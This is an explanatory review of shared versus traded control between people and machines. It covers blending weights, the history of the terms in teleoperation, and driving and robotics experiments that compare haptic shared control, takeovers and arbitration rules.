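# Blending human and AI inputs compared with handing whole tasks to one or the other

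## Sharing a task and handing it over

A person and a machine can work on the same job by acting together, so that what happens at each moment depends on both, or by taking turns, with one in full control until the other takes over. In many cars, for example, a lane-keeping assistant applies a small torque to the steering wheel when the car drifts towards a line. The driver feels the push and can go along with it or resist it, and the two forces together turn the wheel. By contrast, a car with Level 3 automation, as defined by the engineering society SAE, steers and brakes by itself under certain conditions while the driver attends to something else. When those conditions end, the car signals the driver to take over.

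Most driving research has studied handing over control rather than sharing it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a count of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 automation, but only a few studies that compared the two arrangements directly. Carmakers have recently moved towards sharing. According to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade-press report, Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3 for now, while assistants that need a supervising driver are handling more of the driving. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes one such assistant, which lets the driver nudge the car through awkward situations.

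The field still uses the terms *shared control* and *traded control*, a distinction that comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described control as shared when person and computer are "working on the same task at the same time", and as traded when they work on the same task at different times. Sharing can relieve the person of effort or extend what the person could do alone. When control is traded, the computer can back up the person or replace them.

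In traded control, the person delegates the task, watches, and occasionally resumes control, which is called a *takeover*. Control can also switch without the driver pressing a button. Automatic emergency braking activates on its own, and a system could also switch at a given place on the map or when it detects that the driver is distracted. The same car can combine shared and traded control. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who shares the steering with a machine that adds torque, and trades control of the speed by using adaptive cruise control.

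### Fitts's lists

The question of who should do what is older than either term. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited the work of ten psychologists, himself among them, on how a future air traffic system should divide its labour. Their report contains two short lists, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. In slightly shortened form they run:

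| People surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
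| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the lists describe a procedure for dividing a job into functions and giving each one to whichever party does it better. Research on *function allocation* grew from this idea, as did many objections, including that a function need not stay with the same party permanently. Fitts's group was more careful than many of its readers. It compared people with the "present-day" machines of 1951 and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Machines can now store and recall facts on a scale no person can match, so at least one entry in the left-hand column belongs in the right-hand one today.

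In the 1951 report, the group also took the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines, and that machines should therefore do most of the monitoring. The foreword singles this out as a point that readers might dispute, but it has aged better than the lists. Under traded control, monitoring is the person's job whenever the machine is in charge.

### One formula for both

A simple formula covers sharing and trading alike:

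output = w × human input + (1 − w) × machine input

*Blending* computes one output from the human's and the machine's inputs. The *weight* w, between 0 and 1, is the human's share. If a driver's steering input is 10 degrees, the machine's input is 4 degrees and w = 0.7, the car steers 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 degrees. The survey *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) gives this weighted sum as the form that shared control usually takes. Some papers apply the weight to the machine's input instead, so anyone comparing weights across papers has to check which input each weight refers to.

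Selvaggio and colleagues also give the general form, u = h(u_h, u_a; θ). Here u is the command sent to the robot, u_h is the human input, u_a is the machine's input, and θ is whatever the system has worked out about the person, the task or the surroundings. The function h is the *arbitration rule*, which turns the two inputs into one output by taking a weighted sum, picking one of them, or using a more elaborate method.

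Most of the design work goes into the weight, w. A fixed weight is the easiest to build. If a designer sets w to 0.7, the driver has 70 per cent of the steering whether the road is empty or a lorry is drifting into the lane.

A weight that depends on the state, w(x), can differ between those situations. The state x might include the distance to the nearest obstacle, with w at 0.9 in open space and 0.3 half a metre from a wall. It might also include an estimate of what the person is trying to do, which the machine makes by *intent inference*. A common scheme gives the machine more weight as its confidence increases about which of several objects the person is reaching for. The weight changes during a task only when the state changes, so the same state always gives the same weight.

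A weight that depends on time, w(t), can differ between two moments that are otherwise identical. For example, the machine might fade out over four seconds during a takeover, with w rising steadily from 0 to 1. After one second, the driver has a quarter of the steering, whatever the road looks like. A weight can also depend on both x and t, written w(x, t).

When w can only be 0 or 1, the output is either the human input (w = 1) or the machine's (w = 0). This is *discrete allocation*. It includes traded control, where w switches between 0 and 1 during the task, and *deferral*, where a rule decides for each case whether a model answers or passes it to a person. If a rule hands over control of a car at 50 km/h and traffic is moving at about that speed, control could change hands every few seconds. A *dwell time*, the minimum period the system must spend in one mode before it may switch again,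 prevents this but sometimes keeps the system in the wrong mode too long.

When a machine has several things to control, w can be a list with one entry for each. A person might steer a robot arm through space (w = 1 for position) while the computer keeps the gripper facing the object (w = 0 for orientation). This counts as sharing if the task is picking up the cup, but as allocation if orienting the gripper is treated as a separate task, since the computer does that alone.

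Because w can be 0 or 1, blending can always do at least as well as allocation if the designer picks the weights well and the two inputs stay the same whatever w is. The second condition usually fails, because people pay less attention when they know that the machine has the task, and the input they would give if suddenly called upon gets worse. But being free to look away is also the point of handing a task over. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) mostly argue for sharing, but they allow that trading may be preferable when the system can identify every situation that needs a person and leave that person enough time to respond. The operator can then safely do something else, whereas a driver whose input has a weight of 0.7 has to drive the whole way.

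In *haptic shared control*, an important kind of sharing, both parties push on the same wheel, stick or pedal. The forces add up in the hardware, so nobody computes a weighted sum. The steering wheel stays directly linked to the road wheels, whereas in the blending example above the driver turned the wheel for 10 degrees and the car steered 8.2. The driver can feel which way the machine is pushing and can get a larger share of the control by holding on harder, so there is still a kind of weight, which depends partly on the driver's physical effort.

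### Actions, judgements and advice

The same arithmetic that blends actions, such as steering angles, also works on judgements. If a radiologist puts the probability of cancer on a scan at 0.6 and a model puts it at 0.9, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.75. The two cases have little else in common. A steering command lasts a fraction of a second, and the driver sees its effect and corrects the next one, whereas the radiologist usually gives one answer and may not learn for months whether it was right. But a judgement has a true answer that both parties are trying to reach, so their errors can cancel, while two sound plans for getting round an obstacle may have no sensible average.

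Averaging probabilities also assumes that 0.9 means the same thing from both sources. It does if both are well *calibrated*, meaning that nine in ten of the scans each source rates at 0.9 show cancer. If only seven in ten of the scans the model rates at 0.9 show cancer, the model is overconfident, and part of its error carries over into the average.

If the model instead shows its 0.9 to the radiologist, who then decides alone, the arrangement is called *advice*. In the formula, w stays at 1. The model can affect the decision only through the radiologist's judgement, so a designer can't set how much influence it has, though a researcher can estimate afterwards how far the display changed people's answers. The hospital could also use the same model by allocation, letting it report the clearest scans unaided and send the rest to the radiologist. The hope in all three set-ups is *complementarity*,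 which means that the team does better than both the radiologist alone and the model alone.

Abbink and colleagues also exclude warnings and decision support from shared control, because such systems help a person perceive the situation but do not act on it. Their definition requires two parties to interact in the same cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This last condition excludes the computers that keep an unstable military aircraft in the air, since no pilot could do that by hand. The definition covers decisions as well as physical commands. For example, someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair and the wheelchair's computer may share the decision to turn at the next suitable place, provided the user learns of the choice early enough to change it.

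### How the terms arose

Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the phrase "shared control" to work in the early 1970s on manipulators for use in space. Full autonomy was not yet possible, and signal delay made direct remote control very difficult. Hill and Bliss, in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, describe NASA-funded work at the Stanford Research Institute in which they simulated such delays with a mechanical arm. They noted that the delay made it hard even to touch an object without overshooting and perhaps knocking it away.

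Their example of picking up a block uses both arrangements. The operator finds the block on a television picture and directs the arm to it by moving a brace worn on the arm. The operator then trades control to a subroutine, which uses touch sensors to grasp the block and centre it in the jaws. To carry the block, the operator shares control with a second subroutine, sending the arm to its destination while the subroutine adjusts the grip so that the block does not fall. Hill and Bliss had also encountered the problem of the arm jerking at a handover. When the operator changed from the brace to a panel of knobs, one of their control modes made the knobs pick up where the brace had left off, so that the arm did not jump.

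A weight that changes over time appeared almost as early. Freedy, Hull and colleagues (1971), in *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control*, described an "autonomous control subsystem" that at first only observed while the operator did everything. It learned from the operator's choices, using conditional probabilities, and gradually took over until the operator only started or stopped actions. In a pilot experiment, the subsystem needed a fairly short training period before it could make most of the decisions and guide the manipulator through a series of tasks. The pilot showed that the scheme could run, but it provided little evidence about when the weight should change. Hagenow and colleagues place this development at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, while a follow-up paper by Freedy, Weltman and Lyman (1972), *Learning control systems using computer with application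 to remote manipulation*, lists the address of a Californian company, Perceptronics.

"Shared autonomy" entered robotics some twenty years later, and one of its first uses was for ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993. Astronauts could operate it on board, people on the ground could operate it remotely, and it could run by itself. According to *SpaceLab D2 on board Space Shuttle Orbiter ‘Columbia’ (1993)*, up to seven seconds could pass between taking an image and executing a command based on it. A person on the ground therefore could not react to contact forces as they arose, so feedback loops on board made the fine corrections using sensors in the gripper. *ROTEX*, by Hirzinger, Landzettel and colleagues, reports that with this division of work the arm opened and closed connector plugs, assembled structures from parts and caught a free-floating object.

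The project's wording changed before launch. Hirzinger, Grunwald and colleagues (1991), in *A Sensor-based Telerobotic System for the Space Robot Experiment ROTEX*, called the local feedback schemes "shared", in quotation marks. Hirzinger, Heindl and colleagues (1992), in *Multisensory shared autonomy*, described the same schemes as the basis for shared autonomy.

Attempts to distinguish "shared control" from "shared autonomy" have not caught on. Selvaggio and colleagues proposed using "shared control" when a person sets the weight and "shared autonomy" when the system adjusts it. Hagenow and colleagues, with Selvaggio among them, have gone back to treating the terms as synonyms, as most of the literature does. Using "shared control" for any arrangement with an imperfect machine and a necessary human causes more confusion. De Winter and colleagues complain that many of those arrangements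 are traded control. Even a careful search returns both blended and traded arrangements. Of the 195 papers on shared control or shared autonomy that Hagenow and colleagues collected from three robotics venues for 2020 to 2024, they classed 32 as blending inputs and 12 as trading control.

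## Choosing between shared and traded control: evidence from driving

Driving is where researchers have argued most directly about whether to share or trade control. Abbink and de Winter debated the question in front of their students for about ten years, and de Winter and colleagues based their 2022 paper on those debates. In it, Abbink argues for haptic shared control and de Winter for traded control. Petermeijer then accuses both of picking the results that suit them, and tries to work out when each is right.

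All three accept that automation tends to cause certain problems. Drivers lose track of the road or of what the car is currently doing for them, and their skills fade. They have too little to do for long periods and then suddenly too much. Some offset the added safety by driving faster, some rely on the system where it is unreliable, and others get annoyed and switch it off. The evidence is uneven. De Winter notes, for instance, that studies of fading skill among pilots are only correlational. Researchers have mostly observed these problems under traded control, and the debate is about whether shared control would fix them.

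### What each side argues

Abbink begins by arguing that as long as drivers have to answer for a crash that the automation caused, they must be able to step in at any moment. But people who have been doing something else may need 10 to 30 seconds to get back into the task. He argues that traded control works in airliners because pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have much more time to deal with a problem. Drivers have none of these advantages. Yet in a study that Abbink co-wrote, people held the driver responsible for a crash after a sudden automation failure, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

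Under haptic shared control, a driver who feels the automation steering badly can push back while the system stays on, which avoids the risk of a failed handover. Abbink expects the driver to respond with the same fast reflexes people use in walking and cycling. He would accept traded control once carmakers trusted their automation enough to take responsibility for it.

De Winter replies that keeping the driver in the loop also lets the driver's mistakes affect the car. High-speed trains and nuclear power plants exclude their operators from control in critical situations for this reason. Haptic guidance improves lane keeping a little compared with manual driving, but automation can already keep a lane better than people do, so the driver isn't needed if lane keeping is the goal.

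Sharing also creates a conflict that trading avoids. If the car begins to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, the two push the wheel in opposite directions. Software that predicts the driver's intentions can make these conflicts rarer, but its predictions are never perfect. De Winter cites a survey in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found it uncomfortable. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, from the Australasian car-safety assessor ANCAP, similarly lists the need for high torque to override the steering among the features that give drivers a poor experience.

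De Winter also doubts that shared control keeps drivers skilled and aware. Research on motor learning has found that physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn, and may hinder them. A driver who follows the automation's intended path also feels little force from it, so may be unsure whether it is on.

Petermeijer considers it a fallacy to argue for automation on the grounds that human error causes most of the world's road deaths. The law makes the driver responsible for controlling the car, so as long as the car works as designed, the blame falls on the driver by default. The statistic therefore doesn't measure how many of those crashes automation would have prevented.

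### When the automation fails in a curve

Abbink's main example of a driver catching a failure comes from the German Aerospace Center. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had ten people drive a winding road in a simulator, with a 50 km/h speed limit. The drivers steered with a sidestick that could push against their hand, and they tried several levels of automation. At the level called "highly automated", a form of haptic shared control, strong forces on the stick did most of the steering, but the driver still had to add some force in curves. Under full automation, the driver could let go of the stick.

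At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve. The five drivers who were sharing control at the time all stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. The other five had handed over control, and all of them left the road. A split this complete would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The debate paper calls this failure silent, but in the original experiment it came with an acoustic warning. That makes the result look worse for traded control, since none of the five recovered despite the warning. However, the conditions also differed in whether drivers could let go of the stick. Drivers who had to keep their hands on it while the automation steered might have recovered, but no condition tested this. Flemisch and colleagues called their results preliminary and asked readers to use them with caution.

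The same experiment shows why people want to hand the driving over. The drivers also had a visual search task, and completed an average of 6.6 searches while steering manually and 35.2 under full automation. With full automation, they also reported less effort, and the car kept its lane more precisely.

De Winter asks how often a complete failure would happen just before a curve, to a driver who misunderstands the system's limits. Flemisch and colleagues measured what happens after a failure, so their results can't show how often this would happen. Abbink points out that US carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies between July 2021 and May 2022. Nobody can calculate a risk from that number, or compare it with manual driving, without knowing how far those cars drove.

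### Ordinary driving

Failures aside, the benefits of sharing control are small. Abbink cites a 2012 simulator experiment by Mulder and colleagues on a road with mild curves. Drivers with haptic guidance stayed closer to the centre of the lane than drivers steering manually, and closer than the car did when they let go of the wheel and the guidance steered alone. Abbink describes this as a whole "greater than the sum of its parts", which would make it a case of complementarity. But the guidance applied only small forces, so letting it steer alone is a poor test of what automation could do without a driver. De Winter points to a 1998 test vehicle that followed magnetic markers in the road more accurately than a human driver.

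Guidance can also make people drive faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, had 24 people drive a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides. Guidance reduced their average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. But it also raised their average speed from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h, which would give the car about 15 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash.

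Melman and colleagues prevented the extra speed by gradually reducing the guidance torque above a set speed. De Winter would rather have the car enforce the speed limit, which is a form of traded control. But drivers in another simulator study went faster with adaptive cruise control, which is also traded control, so speeding doesn't settle the choice between shared and traded control.

Other results vary with the task. On a wider road, drivers averaged 23 cm from the lane centre without haptic guidance, and 14 and 16 cm with two kinds of it. But in one of de Winter's own experiments, an accelerator pedal that pushed back made drivers keep a slightly less consistent time gap to the car ahead. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.48 seconds without the pedal feedback and 0.49 to 0.55 seconds with it.

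Petermeijer describes a test-track experiment that compared shared with traded control, which none of these lane-keeping and car-following results does. Both conditions used the same control algorithm, and the drivers preferred sharing. The algorithm steered the car close past a parked car. Under traded control, drivers responded by taking over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could correct the path and keep the automation on, but they felt it push against them.

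De Winter is therefore right that sharing produces opposing torques, but in this situation drivers minded them less than losing the assistance. The debate paper cites the experiment as a manuscript in preparation and gives no figures for the size of the preference. Driving past a parked car once also can't show how annoying the torques would become over months of driving.

### One second to avoid a collision

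In an emergency, the driver has very little time to judge whether the automation is right. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. A pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane, leaving about one second to avoid it. The automation then swerved left around the obstacle.

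The drivers were in three groups of 16. In one group, the automation had sole control during the swerve. The driver's steering had no effect on the car, although the driver could feel the automation's torque on the wheel. In the other two groups, the wheel stayed connected, and a motor pulled it towards the automation's target angle. The motor pulled harder the further the wheel was from that angle. At 30 degrees away, the torque was about 3 newton-metres in the weak-guidance group and about 10 in the strong-guidance group.

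Each driver met eight obstacles with the automation working correctly, and then one failure in the final run. For half of the drivers, the automation stayed idle when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was nothing to avoid. The numbers of collisions were:

| | Automation working | False swerve | Automation idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 of 128 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
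| Strong guidance | 6 of 128 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Weak guidance | 29 of 128 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

With weak guidance, drivers had enough control to undo a false swerve, but also to disrupt a correct one. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the 29 collisions to startled drivers fighting the wheel. Strong guidance prevented most of these, but left drivers almost as unable to correct a false swerve as if they had no control. Drivers reported noticing the error but finding it difficult to overpower the motor in time. Although strong guidance is still shared control, in this case it worked much like handing the task over.

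In the idle condition, the automation never switched on, so all three groups steered without help. The differences between them, which could come only from what the drivers had learned to expect or from chance, were not statistically significant. Drivers who had no control during the earlier swerves said they had relied on the automation and had reacted late or not at all. But they took no longer than the others to resume control after a successful swerve, contrary to what the researchers expected.

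It is unclear whether weak guidance helped. Drivers in the weak-guidance group hit 23 per cent of the obstacles when the automation was working and 25 per cent when it was idle. The second figure comes from only eight obstacles, and the experiment had no group that drove manually throughout.

### Reworking the collision estimate

De Winter uses these results to estimate how many collisions each arrangement would cause in 1,000 emergencies. He supposes that the automation works correctly in 99 per cent of them and makes a false swerve in the other 1 per cent. If r is the share in which it works, the estimate is:

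collisions = 1,000 × [r × collision rate when working + (1 − r) × collision rate in a false swerve]

For strong guidance, this gives 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8, or about 55 collisions. The same calculation gives 10 for the machine alone and 228 for weak guidance. Almost all of the difference comes from drivers interfering with correct swerves. False swerves add only 9 collisions to the total for strong guidance and 4 for weak guidance.

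The 99 per cent is an assumption, and changing it gives:

| Automation works in | Machine alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of cases | 1 | 48 | 227 |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

De Winter correctly remarks that the machine alone would still cause the fewest crashes at 75 per cent reliability, but the margin is only 4 collisions in 1,000, and the order reverses at about 73 per cent. The comparison also depends on how the automation fails. If it stayed idle whenever it failed, strong guidance would do better than the machine alone at any reliability below about 84 per cent.

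The samples are small, so the estimates are uncertain. Three collisions in eight false swerves could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent, but this hardly affects the estimate at 99 per cent reliability, because false swerves contribute so little to it. Uncertainty about the machine's own collision rate matters more. The machine had no collisions in 128 attempts, but its true rate could still be 2 per cent, which would raise the estimate for the machine alone from 10 to about 30.

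A bigger problem is that the false swerves in the experiment happened on a clear road. A real car spends far more time on clear roads than in emergencies, so the rate of false swerves should be counted per kilometre driven. Suppose the automation handles 1,000 real emergencies correctly and makes F false swerves over the same distance. There are then F collisions with the machine alone, 47 + 0.875F with strong guidance, and 227 + 0.375F with weak guidance. The machine alone has the fewest collisions if F is below about 360.

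This allows roughly one false swerve for every three real emergencies, and such emergencies are rare. If a driver needed an emergency swerve once every 500,000 km, the automation would have to make fewer than one false swerve in about 1.4 million km. But the experiment always put traffic in the lane the car would swerve into, and a false swerve into an empty lane may do no harm. The formula also treats every collision as equally bad, whether the car hits a deer or an oncoming vehicle.

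The sum also assumes that drivers catch failures equally well however rare the failures are. In another simulator study that de Winter cites, drivers braked later when the automation had been 100 per cent reliable than when it had been 50 per cent. If people get worse at catching failures as the automation improves, keeping them involved becomes less of an advantage. Experience could also work the other way, since drivers who had felt many correct swerves might stop fighting them. The drivers in this experiment had only two short training runs, and neither they nor the automation could brake.

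Abbink argues that emergency systems should be left out of the debate, because shared control is for tasks that either party could do alone and automatic emergency braking acts only when it is too late for the driver to respond. De Winter accuses him of excluding the counterexample to save the theory. But a system's one-second takeover is little evidence about who should steer for the rest of the journey. The results are consistent with a design in which the driver and the automation normally share the steering and the automation takes over for the swerve. De Winter and colleagues mention this combination near the end of their paper, but say it needs more research, including on how to avoid injuring a driver who is holding the wheel.

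### Four seconds, and mistakes on both sides

Shared control does better when drivers have more time and both the driver and the automation can miss obstacles. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people drive a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h, with about four seconds to avoid each obstacle. Each run had ten obstacles, including two that the driver could not see and another two that the automation did not detect.

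The drivers tried haptic shared control and two forms of traded control. In the "autopilot" condition, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the "active safety" condition, the driver steered until the automation detected an obstacle and took over to avoid it. The driver's hands stayed on the wheel, which remained connected, but the motor pushed hard enough to take control.

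When working alone, the driver and the automation each hit the 20 per cent of obstacles that they could not detect. Together they hit 1.8 per cent under haptic shared control, 3.0 per cent with the autopilot and 6.7 per cent with active safety. The overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that shared control is better than traded control.

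The one clear difference came when the driver couldn't see the obstacle. The active-safety arrangement then led to 19 collisions in 66 cases, compared with 4 for the autopilot and 3 for haptic shared control. Under active safety, the wheel suddenly turned for no reason the driver could see, and Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that drivers were often unwilling to let go of it and give up authority. Under haptic shared control, the automation had been pushing on the wheel all along, so its correction may have surprised the driver less.

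Drivers almost always avoided the obstacles that the automation missed, with two collisions in 66 cases under haptic shared control, one with the autopilot and none with active safety. This looks much better for traded control than the result from Flemisch and colleagues, in which everyone who had handed over control left the road. But the drivers in this experiment knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every run, and they only had to steer for about 90 seconds at a time. A driver whose automation has not failed for a year is unlikely to watch as closely.

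The two experiments, both of which Bhardwaj worked on, tested different kinds of takeover, which may explain why they seem to favour opposite answers. With one second left, an automation that ignored the driver's steering avoided every obstacle. In the slower experiment, an automation that took over while the driver could still resist caused the most collisions. Whether the driver can still resist may therefore matter a good deal when the machine takes over in an emergency. The experiments also differed in many other ways, including the speed and how the automation planned its path, so testing this idea requires an experiment in which only the connection to the wheel changes.

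### When to share and when to trade

Petermeijer hypothesises that the choice depends mainly on how complex the surroundings are. Trading should work well on a motorway, where automation can recognise most situations and give early notice of those it can't handle. Shared control should suit more complex surroundings, where automation makes mistakes that nobody predicted and a driver who is already steering can correct them. In the most complex surroundings, such as a city centre with mixed traffic, he expects that people would have to drive manually. He also expects trading to work in more settings as automation improves.

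Complexity is hard to measure directly, so it is more practical for designers to ask how much time the driver would have and how well they know the automation's limits. If the car can always warn the driver ten seconds before it needs help, or bring itself to a safe stop, the driver can do something else. But it can give that warning only for limits it recognises in advance. It may detect that the motorway is about to end, but not that it has misread a road marking. Petermeijer concludes that in urban driving the designer can't know how much time there will be. In that case, the driver should either share the steering or keep both hands close to the wheel.

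Short notice has the opposite effect when control passes from the driver to the machine, because automatic emergency braking can reliably take over in one second and a person can't. The decision to brake is also fairly simple, since braking hard is almost always the right response when a crash is about to happen. Emergency steering is harder to justify, because a mistaken swerve can cause a serious crash that the driver would otherwise have avoided. The case for letting the machine take over therefore depends on both how quickly it acts and how rarely it takes over by mistake.

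The last criterion is who is responsible for a crash. Abbink accepts traded control if the manufacturer takes responsibility, but not if the driver does. This is partly about fairness, since it is unreasonable to blame drivers for failures that the design made hard to catch. A manufacturer's willingness to accept liability is also indirect evidence about reliability, because it gives the company a financial reason to know its system's limits. But accepting liability doesn't make a car safe, and a very cautious company might refuse it for a system that already drives better than people do.

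Metcalfe and colleagues argued more broadly in *IEEE Access* in 2021 that giving each task to either a person or a machine suits only well-structured tasks, and that for other tasks designers should ask how the two can work together. In their "landscape of human-AI partnership", the ability of a person or machine to do a task depends on how certain the information is, how much time there is to respond and how complex the task is.

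This is consistent with Petermeijer's view of motorways, but the driving experiments suggest that a disorderly environment can contain well-structured tasks. A city street is unpredictable, but stopping for a pedestrian one second ahead is a narrow task with an obvious goal. Designers may do better to apply these criteria to each manoeuvre than to a whole journey.

### What carmakers have chosen

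In 2022, de Winter cited Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system as a sign that traded control was advancing. The system worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and could give the driver ten seconds' notice of a takeover. Petermeijer would allow traded control under exactly these conditions. But few journeys consist of slow traffic on an approved motorway, and Mercedes and BMW have since dropped Level 3 for now. Mercedes's newer assistant, which the driver supervises and can nudge, fits Abbink's view that drivers who remain responsible should share control. However, costs and demand may explain the change as well as safety does.

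The rules for assisted driving also keep the driver responsible. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024, covers systems that help with both steering and speed while the driver stays in charge and keeps watching the road. In Abbink's terms, all such systems are candidates for shared control.

Carmakers differ in whether lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, use the term "cooperative steering" for systems in which it does. At the time of their study, the systems from Ford and Nissan worked this way, and those from Tesla and General Motors did not. All four were Level 2 systems, so the driver had the same duty to supervise in each. Someone who changed from a Nissan to a Tesla could find that small steering corrections that had left lane centring on now switched it off.

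## Combining two control commands

On a shared steering wheel, the driver's force and the motor's force combine mechanically. An ordinary joystick has no mechanical link to the robot arm or wheelchair it controls, so software must combine the person's command with the machine's. The simplest method is a weighted sum of the two, called *linear blending*. It can fail badly when the two commands would lead different ways around the same obstacle, and several other designs try to avoid that failure.

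### Linear blending

Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) gave linear blending its standard form. Their earlier version of the work, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), describes the steps for a robot arm that copies the movements of a person's arm. The person wants one of several objects on a table, but the robot is not told which. At every moment, it infers the most likely object, plans a motion towards it, and mixes the next step of that plan with the person's command.

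The robot infers the person's goal from how much of a detour their path would be for each object. Suppose the direct path to a cup was 50 cm, but the person's path so far plus the shortest remaining distance comes to 65 cm. For a bottle, the figures are 60 and 63 cm. The detour is therefore 15 cm if the person wants the cup and 3 cm if they want the bottle. In the model, the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the length of the detour. If every 10 cm divides it by e (about 2.7), and both objects were equally likely at the start, the bottle now has a probability of 77 per cent. The method is less reliable when one object is behind the other, because a small deviation from the line makes the farther one look more likely.

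The robot's share of the blend rises with its confidence about the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older designs are special cases of blending. A force field that pushes the robot away from obstacles amounts to blending with a constant weight. When a robot takes over for the final grasp, the person's weight drops from 1 to 0 near the object.

Eight people tested the system, and tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Tasks took 30 seconds longer when the robot headed for the wrong object than when it headed for the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that letting the robot take charge as soon as it was confident would save time, compared with always limiting its share, only if it was wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of tasks.

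A blend also has to distinguish a command of zero from no command. *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy* (Provan and Sohége, 2018) describes a simulation in which a car made a double lane change while its driver gave no input, as if asleep. The software treated the missing input as a steering angle of zero. The car followed its path very poorly when the driver's input dominated the blend, though it recovered without crashing. The missing input made little difference when the machine's input dominated.

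### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle. The person steers 20 degrees left, the machine steers 20 degrees right, and the two commands are weighted equally. Counting left as negative, the blended command is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle, even though either command alone would have avoided it.

Adjusting the weight prevents a collision only if it gives one party nearly full control. If the obstacle blocks every heading within 12 degrees of straight ahead, any w between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision. The person can see the problem and steer harder, but with equal weights they would have to steer 44 degrees left, instead of 20, to get past on that side.

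Much more capable robots still have this problem. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined joystick commands with those of a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They compared an equal blend, a blend that gave the person more weight the more the two commands differed in direction, and a rule that let the joystick override the robot completely. The robot had full control whenever the joystick was idle, which avoids the sleeping-driver problem. Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm. The success rates were:

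| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Joystick overrides | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no better than the person alone, and people found it no less demanding. Zhou and colleagues suspect this was because the task required the person to keep moving in the opposite direction to the robot, so the two commands largely cancelled out. Dragan and Srinivasa had proved that the person can always escape such a standstill with some other command, unless the machine opposes everything they do. But this is little help if the machine cancels movement in the only useful direction.

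Weighting by agreement solves that problem, since the person gets almost full control when the commands are opposed, but it doesn't solve the obstacle problem. If one command points 45 degrees left and the other 45 degrees right, the rule gives each half the weight, and the vehicle goes straight ahead. In the 20-degree example, the commands are only 40 degrees apart, which the rule treats as close agreement. It gives the machine 99 per cent of the weight, so the vehicle passes safely on the right even though the person wanted to go left. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of blending can drive the robot into obstacles, and note that the person can back out by pushing against its direction of travel.

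Traded control, in which the joystick overrides the robot, had the highest success rate on the real arm. However, the significance tests compared each rule with the person or robot working alone, not with the other rules. With an expert at the joystick, all three rules succeeded in 93 to 97 per cent of attempts at ten simulated tasks, so a skilled person can make up for a crude rule.

Weighted sums are also still used to train robots. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the two commands when a person steps in to correct a robot, and gives the person's command more weight if the commands diverge, the robot is uncertain or the person pushes the control hard.

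### Choosing a route before averaging

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that linear blending discards useful information too early, and so ignores which pairs of human and machine actions make sense together. Suppose the machine has found two safe routes, one slightly better than the other. Linear blending keeps only the better one and averages it with the person's command, even if the person is already taking the other route.

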